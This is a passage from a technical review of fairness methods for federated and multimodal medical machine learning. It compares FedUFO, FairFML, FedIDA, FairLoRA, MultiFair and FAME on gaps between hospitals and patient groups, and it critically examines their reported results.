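During training, each client's weight is $1 + \frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{k' \ne k}(r_k - r_{k'})$. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ gives Hospital A a weight of 1.2 and Hospital B a weight of 0.8. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights would be 3 and −1, and the negative weight would make training raise Hospital B's loss. EAGLE rescales the weights to keep training stable but preserves their signs.

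In an experiment with handwritten digits, five clients had different shares of ambiguous digits. A negative gap means that the shared model did better than the client's own model.

| Objective | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Accuracy | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 88.9% | 0.081 |
| Agnostic federated learning | −0.016 | −0.822 | 88.2% | 0.083 |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 0.3$ | −0.099 | −0.896 | 89.7% | 0.086 |
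| EAGLE, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.002 | −0.506 | 84.3% | 0.034 |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.434 | 0.249 | 81.4% | 0.006 |

The model with $\lambda = 5$ is by far the fairest by the measure that EAGLE targets, but every client would have been better off training alone. A small penalty slightly helped the worst-off client but did not make the gaps more equal. In a second test on handwritten characters, EAGLE lowered the largest gap from 0.106 to 0.073 and reduced accuracy by half a point, but that gap varied by more than 0.1 between runs.

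A small hospital can't estimate $F_k^*$ well. If it has too few records to train a good model of its own, its gap looks small and it gets less protection, although it may need the federation most.

Loss gap parity would also handle a missing modality the way it handles harder cases. A hospital without ECGs has a higher $F_k^*$, and extra training weight can't supply the missing information, so comparing the hospital with its own best loss is reasonable from its point of view. But its patients still get less accurate diagnoses, and if most of them belong to one group, the gap between patient groups remains. Erraji and colleagues did not test on medical data or with missing modalities.

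### Three methods tested on medical records

#### Unified fair federated learning

Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, present FedUFO, which can protect hospitals, patient categories or both. It minimises the worst loss over a limited range of weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda:\, D(\lambda) \le \rho} \sum_g \lambda_g F_g(w)$$

$D$ measures how far the weights are from equal, and $\rho$ is the limit on $D$. The method reduces to ordinary averaging when $\rho = 0$ and minimises the worst group's loss when there is no limit. To protect both hospitals and patient categories, each training step uses the hospital's weight with probability $\beta$ and the category's weight otherwise.

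Zhang and colleagues used four public datasets of tabular records and removed patients with missing values. The largest improvement was on a dataset of 1,000 seriously ill adults split between two simulated hospitals. FedAvg classified 68.8% of test patients correctly at one hospital and 54.3% at the other, and FedUFO cut this 14.5-point gap to 0.9 points. But these percentages are consistent with test sets of only 125 and 35 patients. If the test sets were that small, correct predictions rose from 19 to 23 at the smaller hospital and fell from 86 to 81 at the larger one. On the other three datasets, accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose by about one point.

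The categories in FedUFO can also be outcomes. On records of 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients, FedAvg made correct predictions for 46% of patients with one outcome (death or survival) and 83% of those with the other. FedUFO brought both figures to around 64%. This is more like moving the alert threshold than improving predictions for a demographic group.

The only test of demographic fairness also used the COVID-19 records. The lowest sensitivity in any group rose from 36.1% under FedAvg to 61.6%, while overall accuracy fell from 62.3% to 61.5%. The reported equal opportunity gap fell from 0.318 to 0.160, but the printed formula for it compares precision between groups, not sensitivity. The paper also names race as the sensitive attribute in one place and sex in another, so it is unclear which patients benefited.

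#### FairFML

Li and colleagues designed FairFML to reduce gaps between men and women in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. It adds a penalty to each hospital's loss:

$$F_k(w) + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i \in S_1}\sum_{j \in S_2} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]\,(s_i - s_j)\right)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is patient $i$'s score, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two sexes, and the indicator is 1 when both patients had the same outcome. The penalty grows as the scores of men and women with the same outcome diverge. The paper prints the penalty without the square, but in that form training could lower it by favouring one sex. To find a suitable range for $\lambda$, each hospital raises it until accuracy falls below a set limit, such as 99.5% of the model's accuracy without the penalty.

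Across four simulated sites that differed in race, adding FairFML's penalty to FedAvg reduced the average equalized odds gap from 11.9 points to 6.6 and lowered AUROC from 0.876 to 0.867. Combining the penalty with Per-FedAvg, which adapts the model to each site, reduced the gap to 4.4 points, 65% below the centralized model's gap, with an AUROC of 0.870. The average AUROC loss was small, but at one site FairFML with FedAvg had an AUROC 0.023 lower than the centralized model's.

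Each site's test set had about 60 patients with a good recovery, divided between men and women, so the gaps at single sites are imprecise. The study included only patients with complete data.

#### Penalties combined with oversampling

*Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends this penalty to more than two groups, so that it can cover race and sex together. Its method, FedIDA, also balances the training data. It sets a target number of patients for each combination of group and outcome, randomly samples from the larger combinations, and fills the smaller ones with copies of existing patients' data with random noise added.

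They tested it on the same cardiac arrest registry. For logistic regression, these were the average gaps across four sites:

| Training | AUROC | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in precision | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.885 | 18.0 points | 34.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Oversampling only | 0.874 | 14.8 points | 31.1 points | 16.1 points |
| Penalty only, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.851 | 15.0 points | 29.5 points | 13.9 points |
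| Both, $\lambda = 2.5$ | 0.855 | 13.4 points | 27.9 points | 13.1 points |

Oversampling alone achieved about 70% of the reduction in the false positive gap, with about a third of the loss in AUROC. A federation worried mainly about false alarms might reasonably use oversampling alone. None of the three gaps compares sensitivity, so the table can't show whether the classifier missed good recoveries more often in one group.

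Wu and colleagues also prove that balancing the data improves fairness with high probability. The proof holds the model fixed and compares its gap on the original data with its gap on the balanced synthetic data. It is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on balanced data treats real patients more equally, and the experiments are better evidence.

Balancing outcomes within each group also changes how common the outcome appears to be, so, as with reweighting, a hospital would need to recalibrate the model before using its scores as risk estimates.

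### FairFedMed and FairLoRA

The FairFedMed benchmark by Li and colleagues covers more patient groups than these tests, and it uses images. Its eye dataset has 16,681 patients from Massachusetts Eye and Ear, each with a flat image of the back of the eye (a fundus image) and a three-dimensional scan of the retina (an OCT scan). The task is to detect glaucoma, which 49% of the patients have, according to a separate visual field test.

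The patients are 76.9% White, 14.7% Black and 8.4% Asian. Li and colleagues divided them into three simulated sites of similar size that differ modestly in race, sex, language and ethnicity. They tested each type of image separately, so no experiment combined the two types or left one out. For the second dataset, of chest X-rays, they treated the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR collections as two sites.

#### The methods compared

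FedAvg and FedHEAL train the whole network, but FedHEAL uses only selected local updates. PromptFL and FedOTP start from CLIP, a large pre-trained model that matches images with text. Both keep CLIP frozen and learn only its text prompts. ViTAdapter inserts small trainable layers. Of these five methods, only FedHEAL has a mechanism meant to improve fairness.

FairLoRA, the new method, also starts from CLIP. It adapts the frozen image encoder with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a large matrix of weights $W_0$. For a patient in group $g$, the matrix becomes

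$$W = W_0 + U S_g V$$

$U$ and $V$ contain the singular vectors, which are patterns that all groups share. $S_g$ contains the singular values, which set how strongly each pattern counts for group $g$. The larger of the two networks tested has 12 patterns, so each group has only 12 numbers of its own in each correction.

Training on a Black patient's image updates $U$, $V$ and the singular values for Black patients, but not the other groups' singular values. The server then averages $U$, $V$ and each group's singular values across hospitals. A group's values can therefore be learned from its patients at every hospital, even if each hospital has few of them, while the patterns in $U$ and $V$ are learned from all patients' images. At the start, half of the singular values are the same for all groups, and the other half are set so that each group's largest values are on different patterns.

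#### Higher accuracy, wider gaps in some tests

These are the results by race for fundus images at two of the three sites. The gap is the equal opportunity difference, in percentage points.

| Method | Site 2: AUC | Site 2: AUC, Black patients | Site 2: gap | Site 3: AUC | Site 3: AUC, Black patients | Site 3: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.6 | 78.6 | 23.5 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 19.4 |
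| PromptFL | 72.6 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 74.7 | 73.2 | 9.7 |
| FedOTP | 72.7 | 71.0 | 15.6 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 10.7 |
| ViTAdapter | 75.5 | 70.8 | 17.7 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 17.3 |
| FairLoRA | 80.2 | 72.7 | 19.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 | 28.0 |

At both sites, FairLoRA has the highest overall AUC but a wider gap than PromptFL and FedOTP. At Site 3, its gap is nearly three times PromptFL's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are "slightly higher" than those of the prompt-based methods and give more weight to the equity-scaled AUC, which combines accuracy and fairness.

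At Site 3, FairLoRA also did worse than PromptFL when judged by the worst-served group. Its lowest group AUC was 71.0 (for Black patients), compared with 72.5 for PromptFL (for Asian patients). FairLoRA's AUC was 9.4 points higher than PromptFL's for Asian patients and 3.8 points higher for White patients, but 2.2 points lower for Black patients. A federation that judged methods by overall AUC would still choose FairLoRA there.

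FairLoRA's advantage is clearer on the other image types. On OCT scans at the same two sites, its AUC was about 4 to 5 points higher than PromptFL's for every race, with similar equal opportunity gaps. On chest X-rays at the MIMIC-CXR site, its AUC for Black patients was 82.3, compared with 70.9 for PromptFL, and its equal opportunity gap was 6.4 points, compared with 21.1. The chest X-ray comparison includes only the prompt and adapter methods, so it doesn't show whether FairLoRA would beat plain FedAvg.

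Some of the improvement comes simply from adapting the image encoder. In a comparison by race on fundus images, ordinary LoRA, which has no group-specific values, raised AUC by 3% over PromptFL.

All the eye patients came from one hospital in an affluent city. Only 1.6% preferred Spanish, which leaves about 18 such patients in each site's test set, half of them with glaucoma. Comparisons between language groups are therefore much less reliable than those between races.

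### Group labels and combinations of groups

FairLoRA requires a patient's race as an input, and many hospitals don't record race reliably. For patients whose race is missing, Li and colleagues suggest averaging the groups' singular values, weighted by each group's share of the population. On OCT scans, this lowered overall AUC from 83.3 to 82.8 and widened the equal opportunity gap from 17.7 to 18.4 points.

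That answers the practical objection but raises doubts about the design. The values for White patients dominate the average, yet using it lowered the AUC for Black patients by only 0.2 points. If group-specific values mattered much at prediction time, replacing them with the average should have lowered the AUC more.

Wu and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that the final model should use only non-sensitive features. FairFML and FedIDA meet this condition because they need group labels for training and testing but not for prediction. FedMinMax likewise needs the labels only to weight patients and measure losses. Hospitals still have to record the labels for enough patients, and these methods do not protect groups that no hospital records.

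Protecting groups defined by one attribute can leave gaps between groups defined by another. Chang and Shokri found that reweighting by sex barely changed the race gap. FairLoRA encodes one attribute at a time, so adapting for race and adapting for language produce different models. Li and colleagues propose a separate set of singular values for each attribute but leave this to future work.

FedIDA handles combinations directly, and its tests included eight groups, some with less than 1% of the patients. In the cardiac arrest registry, 1% is 74 people. At the average recovery rate, about eight of them would have a good outcome, or about two at each of four sites if spread evenly. Oversampling with noisy copies can give those two patients more weight, but it adds no information about how other patients in the group would differ.

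### Conflict between local and global fairness

If every hospital trains a fair model on its own patients, the average of those models may still be unfair across the whole population. Su, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning*, attribute this to differences in the size and make-up of hospitals' data. They prove that when hospitals differ greatly, training together under fairness constraints can reach a smaller fairness gap than combining fair models trained separately.

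mFairFL limits the difference between each group's result and the population's. Each hospital sends the server its loss, its fairness measures for each group, and its gradients, which specify how it would change the model. The server compares the directions of the hospitals' gradients using cosine similarity. If the similarity between two hospitals falls below a target that changes during training, the server adds a multiple of one hospital's gradient to the other's before averaging. This is meant to stop a hospital with very large gradients from overriding the rest.

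Adjusting gradients can't remove every conflict. In the earlier two-hospital example, a model with no racial gap inside either hospital still had an overall sensitivity of 84% for White patients and 66% for Black patients. This happened because most of the sick Black patients went to Hospital 3, which had no radiology reports.

Suppose that 60% is the best any model can do at Hospital 3 without reports, and that 90% is the best at Hospital 1. To make overall sensitivity equal, the model would have to detect only 67.5% of sick White patients at Hospital 1:

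$$0.8 \times 67.5 + 0.2 \times 60 = 66 = 0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 60$$

The 18-point global gap would close, a 22.5-point gap would open inside Hospital 1, and no Black patient would be better off.

A minimax objective is more sensible here. Papadaki and colleagues choose it partly because it avoids unnecessary harm, meaning that it makes a group's results worse only if that helps the worst-served group. Lowering sensitivity for White patients at Hospital 1 would help nobody, so the objective provides no reason to do it. But the principle allows any amount of harm to other groups if the worst-served group benefits even slightly, as when Hospital A's loss rose by 0.41 to lower Hospital B's by 0.14.

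A federation can also compromise between the two kinds of fairness. In FedUFO, raising $\beta$ made accuracy more equal between hospitals but less equal between patient categories. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of $\beta$ to users. In the two-hospital example, though, no setting of $\beta$ would raise Black patients' sensitivity above 66%, because most of them would still be diagnosed without a report.

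## Correcting modality imbalance and patient-group gaps together

Giving more weight to a neglected modality can widen the gap between patient groups, because the same type of data can be more informative for one group than for another. Closing the group gap can also leave a useful modality undertrained. Most methods correct either the modality imbalance or the group gap, but not both.

In *RadFusion*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared how well models using different data types detected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in women and men. They trained one model on CT scans and another on health records from one hospital, then averaged the two models' predicted probabilities. The 190 test cases included 56 women and 54 men with a clot.

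| Input | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan | 0.844 | 0.730 | 58.9% | 53.7% |
| Health record | 0.918 | 0.924 | 85.7% | 74.1% |
| Both | 0.953 | 0.936 | 91.1% | 85.2% |

The CT model had a much lower AUROC for men than for women, and adding CT to the health record improved AUROC more for women. But the health-record model had the wider sensitivity gap between men and women, and adding CT halved it. A method that favours the "fairer" modality could therefore favour either one, depending on the measure. The samples are also so small that the 11.6-point gap for health records amounts to about six men.

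The patient group that gets better predictions can differ between modalities. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an example for glaucoma in 2,000 test patients. The best model for images of the back of the eye had an AUC of 82.4 (out of 100) for White patients and 79.5 for Black patients, while the best model for clinical notes had 86.0 for White patients and 89.4 for Black patients. Sensitivity at 90% specificity was one to two points higher for Black patients with either input, so the order of the groups did not reverse on that measure.

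An invented example shows how the two corrections can work against each other. A model adds an image score and a note score, with weights $w$ and $1-w$. The scores are independent among sick patients and among healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Sick patients score higher than healthy ones by $d_X$ on the image and $d_R$ on the note, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\,d_X + (1-w)\,d_R}{\sqrt{2\left(w^2 + (1-w)^2\right)}}\right)$$

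where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The note is equally informative for both groups ($d_R = 1.2$), but the image is much more informative for group A ($d_X = 1.5$) than for group B ($d_X = 0.5$).

| Weight on the image | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Moving from a 20% image weight to equal weights helps group A, slightly harms group B and more than doubles the gap between them. Ignoring the image closes the gap, but both groups do worse than with the 20% weight.

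### How MultiFair works

MultiFair, the method by Zubair and colleagues, adjusts training for modalities and patient groups at the same time. It trains on pooled data.

The modality balancing factor depends on how fast each modality is improving. If $\Delta A_i$ is the latest change in the AUC of modality $i$, then

$$B_i = \rho\,\frac{\sum_{k \ne i} |\Delta A_k|}{\sum_k |\Delta A_k|}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The size of each training step for that modality's encoder is multiplied by $B_i$. With $\rho = 1.2$, if the AUC of retinal scans has just risen by 0.03 and that of fundus images by 0.01, the factors are 0.3 and 0.9. The slower modality takes larger steps. A weakness is that an encoder's AUC can stop changing because it has learned all it can, and the formula treats that encoder like one that has been neglected.

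Gradient alignment adds a penalty when the modalities pull the model in different directions:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i B_i\left(1 - \cos(\nabla_{\text{fusion}}, \nabla_i)\right)$$

The cosine compares the direction of modality $i$'s gradient with that of the fusion module. The penalty is zero when they agree.

To correct group gaps, the method needs each group's AUC for each modality. An ordinary AUC counts correctly ordered pairs of sick and healthy patients, so it doesn't change smoothly with the model's parameters, and training can't use its gradient. MultiFair replaces it with a smooth version:

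$$\tilde{A}_{g,i} = 1 - \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{p,n} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_p - s_n)}\right)$$

Here $s_p$ and $s_n$ are the scores of a sick and a healthy patient from group $g$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of each in the batch. A pair contributes 0.87 if the sick patient scores 2 higher than the healthy one, 0.31 if the scores are equal, and −1.13 if the sick patient scores 2 lower. Because batches are small, the method keeps a running average that weights the previous value at 90% and the current batch at 10%.

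If a batch contains no sick or no healthy patients from a group, the method uses 0.5 for that group. A value of 0.5 means random guessing on the ordinary scale, but equal scores give only 0.31 on this one, so the substitute can make a badly served group look better than it is. This can happen often. In the retinal dataset, where 8.5% of patients are Asian and 48.7% have glaucoma, a random batch of 32 has about a 44% chance of including no sick or no healthy Asian patients. If only 10% had glaucoma, the chance would be about 78%.

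The fairness term has two parts. One is a penalty, $L_{\text{fair}}$, equal to the average distance between each group's AUC and the mean over groups, computed for each modality and then averaged. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{fair}}$$

The other part changes the size of the encoder's steps again, by the factor

$$f_i = \sum_g p_g\left(1 + \delta\,\frac{\bar{A}_i - A_{g,i}}{\tau}\right)$$

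where $p_g$ is the group's share of the batch, $A_{g,i}$ is its running average and $\bar{A}_i$ is the mean over groups. Both parts operate only when the combined model's best and worst group AUCs differ by at least $\tau$.

This factor gives a small group limited protection because it applies to everyone in the batch. Suppose a group with 15% of the patients has an AUC of 0.80 and everyone else has 0.88. With $\delta = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.04$, the factor is $0.15 \times 1.4 + 0.85 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, so the encoder learns more slowly from all patients, including the group with the lower AUC. Most of the reduction in the gap must therefore come from the penalty.

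The penalty also encourages equal performance within each modality, which is stricter than equal performance of the combined model. In the glaucoma data, images favoured White patients and notes favoured Black patients, so the two biases could partly cancel when combined. Requiring equality in each modality could therefore reduce accuracy somewhat for patients who have both, but it would help patients who have only an image or only a note, because they have no second modality to offset the bias.

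### Three datasets and the ablations

The October 2026 version tests MultiFair on three datasets. FairVision has 10,000 patients, each with a fundus image and a three-dimensional retinal scan. FairCLIP has 10,000 patients, each with a fundus image and a clinical note. The CheXpert data have about 188,000 chest X-ray studies. The table gives each dataset's results beside those of a strong comparison model. CGGM and OGM balance modalities but not patient groups. MultiFair takes its modality balancing from CGGM.

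| Dataset and groups | Model | Overall AUC | Lowest group AUC | Gap in AUC | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairVision, race | CGGM | 84.5 | 82.4 (Black) | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| FairVision, race | MultiFair | 86.3 | 83.2 (Black) | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| FairCLIP, race | OGM | 89.5 | 88.4 (Black) | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| FairCLIP, race | MultiFair | 91.5 | 91.1 (Black) | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| CheXpert, sex | Frontal X-ray only | 78.9 | 78.7 (men) | 0.5 | 2.9 |
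| CheXpert, sex | MultiFair | 80.7 | 80.5 (men) | 0.4 | 2.1 |

MultiFair's best result was improving performance for the worst-served group in all three comparisons. It did not reduce the equalized odds gap by race on either glaucoma dataset. Zubair and colleagues acknowledge that MultiFair improves ranking within groups and does not directly target gaps at a shared threshold. A fairness method that ignores modality balance had an equalized odds gap of only 7.0 points on FairVision, but its AUC was 79.7.

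The results look better when measured by sensitivity at 90% specificity. On FairVision, sensitivity was 69.2% for men and 62.5% for women under CGGM, and 68.4% and 65.2% under MultiFair. The gap by race fell from 3.9 points to 1.7. These results are hard to reconcile with an equalized odds gap of 14.5 points unless most of that gap is in false alarms or the sensitivity test used a separate threshold for each group. The equalized odds result is more relevant to a hospital that uses one threshold for everyone.

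The ablation on FairVision is the most direct evidence that the two corrections interact. With the fairness part alone, AUC was about 77 for both men and women. With modality balancing alone, overall AUC was much higher, but men and women differed by 6 to 7 points. With both, AUC was 88.1 for men and 84.4 for women. The equality in the fairness-only version was worth little because AUC was lower for both sexes than under the full method.

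Another test made all racial groups the same size by duplicating patients from small groups or sampling fewer from large ones. On FairVision, the AUC gap stayed between 5 and 6 points, so unequal group sizes were not the main cause of the gap. On FairCLIP, duplication widened the gap from 3.3 to 6.3 points.

### Missing X-ray views

The CheXpert test uses naturally missing data, although its two "modalities" are views of the same chest. Every study in the test has a frontal view, and about 17% also have a lateral (side) view. MultiFair masks the missing view and oversamples complete studies until they make up about 40% of each batch.

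Its AUC was 80.7, against 75.0 and 75.2 for two existing methods designed for missing modalities. Those are weak comparisons, since an ordinary network reached 78.9 with only the frontal view and 78.7 with both views. The lateral view evidently added little, so this is a mild test of losing a modality. The paper doesn't report separate results for patients with one view and patients with two.

The fairness part of the training uses only studies with both views. Even with oversampling, only 17% of the training samples for edema had both, compared with 61% for X-rays with no abnormal finding. The method therefore estimates the sex gap for edema from patients who may be unlike the rest, which brings the complete-case problem into training. Readers can't judge how much this matters from the table that should show how often the fairness correction was active, because its percentages are identical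 to the shares of samples with both views.

Rare findings often required the substitute value of 0.5, including in 26% of batches for the category "pleural other" and 15% for fractures. The only patient attribute was sex, and the gap was already small without correction, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether MultiFair could close a large gap when one group has fewer tests.

### Weighting modalities by fairness

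Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, give more weight to modalities whose errors fall more evenly across groups. They measure this with an error disparity index. If $e_s$ is the error rate in group $s$ and $e$ is the overall rate, then

$$D_s = \frac{e_s - e}{\max(e, 1-e)}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|S|}\sqrt{\sum_{s \in S} D_s^2}$$

Squaring prevents opposite errors from cancelling. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 15% and 5%. The plain average of $D_s$ is zero, but $D$ is 0.039. FAME averages $D$ over age, ethnicity and insurance to get $D_m$ for each modality, and updates the modality's weight after each pass through the data:

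$$w_m \leftarrow w_m + \gamma\left(\max_j D_j - D_m\right)$$

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With three modalities, disparities of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights move from one-third each to 24%, 38% and 38% after ten passes. A learned gate also adjusts individual features, and the loss penalizes disparity.

FAME measures $D_m$ using a small prediction head attached to each modality, but training never updates these heads. The error rates therefore come from essentially arbitrary predictions, and may be a poor measure of how fairly a trained model could use that modality.

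Hooman and colleagues tested FAME on pooled records of 33,721 intensive care patients, using demographics, structured clinical data and notes. The error-rate gap in this table combines differences in sensitivity and false positive rate, averaged over the three patient attributes.

| Model | Death: AUROC | Death: error-rate gap | Ventilation: AUROC | Ventilation: error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
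| Equal weights | 0.93 | 6.9% | 0.83 | 6.9% |
| Fairness weights only | 0.92 | 7.0% | 0.88 | 7.2% |
| Feature gate only | 0.86 | 15.5% | 0.67 | 8.8% |
| FAME | 0.94 | 4.3% | 0.84 | 0.6% |
| Demographics left out | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.78 | 2.6% |

The full method had the smallest gaps, but weighting modalities by fairness did not reduce them on its own. On the disparity index, which FAME is designed to lower, it scored 2.8% for ventilation, worse than the 1.3% achieved by leaving out demographics. On a third task, predicting long stays from the first day's data, FAME had an AUROC of 1.00, which is implausibly good and suggests that information about the outcome leaked into the inputs.

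The main change during training was that the weight on demographics fell. The best version weighted structured data and notes nearly equally. FAME also gives a modality the same weight for every patient, so it can't favour images for one group and notes for another. Sometimes the least fair modality is too useful to drop. In the emergency data that Sampath and colleagues used to predict intensive care, vital signs had the widest race gap in sensitivity but also by far the highest AUROC, 0.799 compared with 0.618 for ECGs.

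### The closest federated methods

Neither MultiFair nor FAME has a federated version. *Federated Cross-Modal Retrieval with Missing Modalities via Semantic Routing and Adapter Personalization* comes closest in handling missing modalities. Its method, RCSR, matches photographs with captions. In its main test, half of the 30 clients had only images or only text. RCSR combines minimax weighting, which gives more weight to clients with high losses, with a learned router that gives more weight to clients whose updates fit the shared model.

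Raw losses would be misleading, because clients with different modalities train on different tasks. Clients with both modalities had losses of roughly 1 to 5, and the others 0.1 to 0.5. In each round, the server multiplies a client's weight by $e^{0.1 \times \text{loss}}$. With raw losses of 3 and 0.3, after 20 rounds the client with both modalities would have over 200 times the weight of the other. RCSR therefore divides each client's loss by the average for clients with the same modalities.

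The worst client did slightly better under the full method than under FedAvg (0.45 compared with 0.43), but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of minimax weighting. Removing minimax weighting lowered average performance on one dataset from 38.9% to 36.8%.

In medicine, dividing by the average would have much the same drawback as loss gap parity. If every hospital without ECGs did badly, each would be close to their average and get no extra weight.

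Chen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Group-Level Fairness Disparities in Federated Visual Language Models*, address gaps between demographic groups in photographs of faces, which are analogous to gaps between patient groups. Clients keep a large image-and-text model frozen and train only small prompts. The method encodes phrases such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", finds the directions that distinguish them, and removes those directions from the image features. The server then weights each client's prompts by accuracy × (1 − bias), with both measured on a shared validation set.

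For judging whether a celebrity looked young or old, the method had a balanced accuracy of 0.862, compared with 0.839 for the best competing method. Its equalized odds gap was 0.046, compared with 0.053, but the gap varied by at least 0.03 between runs. Without the fairness-based averaging, the gap was 0.048, so that step had almost no measurable effect. No images or text were missing, and the tasks were not medical.

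This weighting is nearly the opposite of minimax. If two hospitals' models have the same bias of 0.05 but accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70, the models get weights of 56% and 44%. A hospital whose model is less accurate because it lacks a modality would lose influence, even though its patients may need the shared model most. Removing demographic directions is riskier in medicine, where a feature related to age may also be a sign of disease.

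As of December 2026, searches of preprints found no study that combines federated training, missing modalities and a comparison of demographic groups on medical data. A study published only in a journal could have escaped them. The nearest ones each lack at least one element:

| Study | Federated | Missing modalities | Groups compared | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | yes | yes | none | yes |
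| Li and colleagues | yes | no | race, sex and others | yes |
| Wu and colleagues (2D-FedSMKL) | yes | yes | none | no |
| RCSR | yes | yes | none | no |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | no | sex | no |
| Zubair and colleagues | no | yes | sex, when views were missing | yes |
| Hooman and colleagues | no | no | age, ethnicity, insurance | yes |
| Sampath and colleagues | no | yes | race, sex | yes |

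### What a federated medical version would need

A federated version would first need to know how well each modality works for each group. Batches are too small for this, so each hospital could compute the figures over all its validation patients once per round. Let $P_{k,g,m}$ be the number of pairs at hospital $k$ made up of one sick and one healthy patient from group $g$, both with modality $m$. If $A_{k,g,m}$ is the AUC over those pairs, the server can compute

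$$A_{g,m} = \frac{\sum_k P_{k,g,m}\,A_{k,g,m}}{\sum_k P_{k,g,m}}$$

A hospital without the group or the modality has no pairs, so it is left out of the estimate, just as FedCoRe gives zero weight to a hospital with no valid pairs. Excluding it is safer than entering 0.5 or counting its group gap as zero. MultiFair restricts its estimate to complete records, but that is unnecessary here because patients need only modality $m$ to contribute.

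Weighting hospitals by their number of pairs, each made up of one sick and one healthy patient, strongly favours large hospitals. A hospital with 40 sick and 360 healthy patients from a group has 14,400 pairs, while one with 4 sick and 36 healthy has 144. The small hospital treats 9% of these patients but gets 1% of the weight. Weighting by the number of sick patients would restore its share but make the estimate noisier.

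The server needs only the two sums in the formula, so secure aggregation could hide each hospital's figures. But if only one hospital has ECGs, the sum for ECGs is that hospital's own figure. A sensible rule would be to release a sum only when several hospitals contribute, and otherwise leave the group's training weight unchanged. The modality with the narrowest training population would then get the least protection against patient-group gaps. Repeated releases also leak more than a single audit would, which is a reason to update the weights less often, for example every ten rounds.

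With these estimates, the server could send back a training weight for each combination of group and modality. A hospital that treats only one group would still train encoders for the modalities it has, but it couldn't tell from its own data whether the gap between groups was growing. So it should take few local steps between averaging rounds to keep its model from drifting far from what the other groups need.

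The method would also have to check the combined prediction for each patient group with each combination of available modalities, using the data those patients actually have. Balancing the modalities can't remove a gap that arises because patient groups don't all receive the same medical tests.
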